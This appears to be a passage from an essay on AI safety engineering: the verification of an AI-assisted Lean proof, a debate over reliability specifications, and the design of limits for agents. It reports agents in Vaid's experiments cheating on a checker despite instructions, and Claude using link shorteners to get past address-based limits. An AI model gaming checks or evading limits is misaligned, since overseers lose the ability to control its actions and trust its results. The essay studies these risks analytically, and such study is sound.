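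In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they checked Alpöge's proof. To confirm that it proved the right statement, they used two independent tools to compare his theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already examined. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, given the usual foundations of mathematics. The checks used a plain export of the proof so that harmful code hidden in the original could not interfere with them.

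Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker finished in less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks on other computers and published the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. People are taking longer to understand the proof. On 22 November, Rubinstein's working guide for human readers, also written with AI, still assumed thirteen of its steps.

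So people could rely on an AI model's work without understanding the model or even the proof. This depended on having an exact definition of success and on proofs being far easier to check than to find, conditions that are rare outside mathematics. Dung and Mai's sixth condition describes the opposite case, in which judging work is not much easier than doing it.

An automatic check can fail if the definition is slightly wrong. In Vaid's experiments, a program also checked the agents' work, but one of its tests required a wrong answer, so the program rejected every honest solution and accepted the cheats. Developers cannot write a kernel that accepts only fair business decisions or harmless advice, because nobody has an exact definition of either.

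### The dispute over established engineering practice

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI developers should adopt the methods of other engineering fields. In 2021 Achiam called the wholesale rejection of those fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 Achiam asked for a proper specification, with hundreds of pages on how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

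Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, quotes these remarks and replies to them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In Byrnes's account, when engineers build something that has to work, they start by knowing exactly what it should do and in what surroundings. They also understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They add backups and margins where these predictions show they are needed. They then test it and compare the measurements with the predictions, and any mismatch may reveal something they had not thought of.

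An engineer can specify a sensor completely by stating how often it must give a reading and how large its error may be. Byrnes asks what the specification would be for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written down how to run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist yet. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not imagined.

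Byrnes still thinks developers need these practices. Colleagues of his built an instrument for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it for heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work the first time it got there, and it did. Byrnes thinks developers will face a similar situation when an advanced AI first has the chance to take power irreversibly, because they won't get a second try. He considers exact specifications and deep understanding a bare minimum for that situation, and says nobody knows how to achieve them for AI.

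This challenges the basis of the engineers' argument. Backups, tests and limits let engineers do without a complete list of failures, but in Byrnes's account they work because the engineers know so much else. Bloomfield and Rushby hold a similar view of aviation. The airliner industry also had decades of experience operating very similar designs, which a new kind of AI would lack.

Barak is more optimistic, and agrees with Achiam about specifications. Countries govern companies through hundreds of thousands of pages of laws, with courts to settle conflicts between them, rather than through a few abstract principles. Barak wants AI to follow a detailed specification to the letter where it is clear, and otherwise to follow its spirit as a jury of ordinary people would understand it. Barak also expects safety to need many layers rather than a single brilliant solution. Some of these layers need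 preparation. For example, a new way to find software flaws is of little use without a system for sending out repairs.

Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to make an AI follow a specification as reliably as high-stakes uses require, or how to find all the contradictions in a specification. Aviation has reached a rate of about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but Barak notes that the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100, and AI developers do not have that long.

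Barak and Byrnes disagree most clearly about understanding. Barak points out that people already get companies and complex software to meet specifications without fully understanding how they work. Companies do often break rules and software often crashes, but society tolerates this because it can usually repair the damage. The comparison therefore holds only if mistakes by advanced AI are also repairable. Barak thinks they would be, as long as well-behaved AI systems have far more resources than badly behaved ones, just as one hostile state cannot rule a world of stronger ones. Byrnes expects AI to become able to displace humans altogether, which would leave nobody to make repairs.

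One reply to Byrnes is that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do. Byrnes answers with a dilemma. If the AI follows the letter of its prohibitions, a clever one will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough. The second conclusion seems hasty, since well-meaning people still need detailed rules to know what others expect of them. The dilemma also applies only to rules that the AI has to interpret. Withholding an internet connection, for example, limits what the AI can do however it reads its instructions. A commenter on Byrnes's essay makes a related point by citing Leveson's STPA, which starts from unwanted outcomes and the states that lead to them, not from a description of everything the system should do.

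Another reply is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can try each version where little is at stake and correct what goes wrong. Byrnes thinks the speed of progress doesn't matter, because safe tests will always differ from high-stakes use. If people feared that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, tests at a tenth and then a fifth of its power would not reassure them. Similarly, a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail on its first drive in cold rain.

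How well these comparisons fit depends on whether problems give any warning. A small bomb gives no hint of whether a larger one will ignite the air. But a researcher found in an inexpensive experiment that Vaid's agents changed their behaviour drastically when they went from working alone to working in a team. Gradual deployment can reveal many problems like this. It can't reveal the kind Byrnes is worried about, a problem that appears only once AI systems have the power to stop people from fixing it.

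Some commenters would apply the engineers' methods on a smaller scale. One proposes making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks first, just as car makers make cars reliable without solving every problem of road traffic. Another observes that there will be many AI systems, not one. If 99.9% of them behave well, handling the rest becomes a problem of building reliable systems from unreliable parts. By von Neumann's calculation, a vote of three would then go wrong about three times in a million, provided the bad 0.1% are scattered at random. But copies of one model are identical, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave is likely to affect the others in the same way.

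### Agents that work around limits

A relief valve works partly because the gas in the tank does not look for another way out. An AI agent may look for a way around a limit, even without any hostile purpose, because the limit keeps it from finishing its task and it has learned in training to keep trying different approaches.

Claude's use of link-shortening services is a small example. A shortener replaces one web address with another that leads to the same page, so a limit that depends on the address may no longer apply. Anthropic's engineers had presumably not thought of this, and other routes may remain even if they block shorteners. The strength of the limit therefore depends on how well the agent can search for ways around it.

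Some limits withstand this better than others. An instruction is the weakest. Every agent in Vaid's experiments was told not to cheat, but most ignored the instruction after seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 always obeyed, which suggests that some models are much less inclined to break such rules. But a developer who relies on this is relying on the model's good behaviour, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. A filter on web addresses does not depend on the model's obedience, though it may have gaps. Removing the connection leaves far fewer gaps, because an agent would have to find a route that its developers had overlooked, such as a shared computer or a person willing to pass on a message.

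Designers therefore have to choose limits for an AI agent as they would against an attacker, even if they have no reason to think the agent is hostile. This is fairly easy for a model under test or one that writes mathematical proofs, since neither needs to reach the outside world. But an agent that runs a company, as in Byrnes's example, has to send messages, sign contracts and spend money. Its owner could cap its spending and require a person to approve contracts above a certain value, but no simple device can separate harmful messages from ordinary ones, because the two would look much alike.
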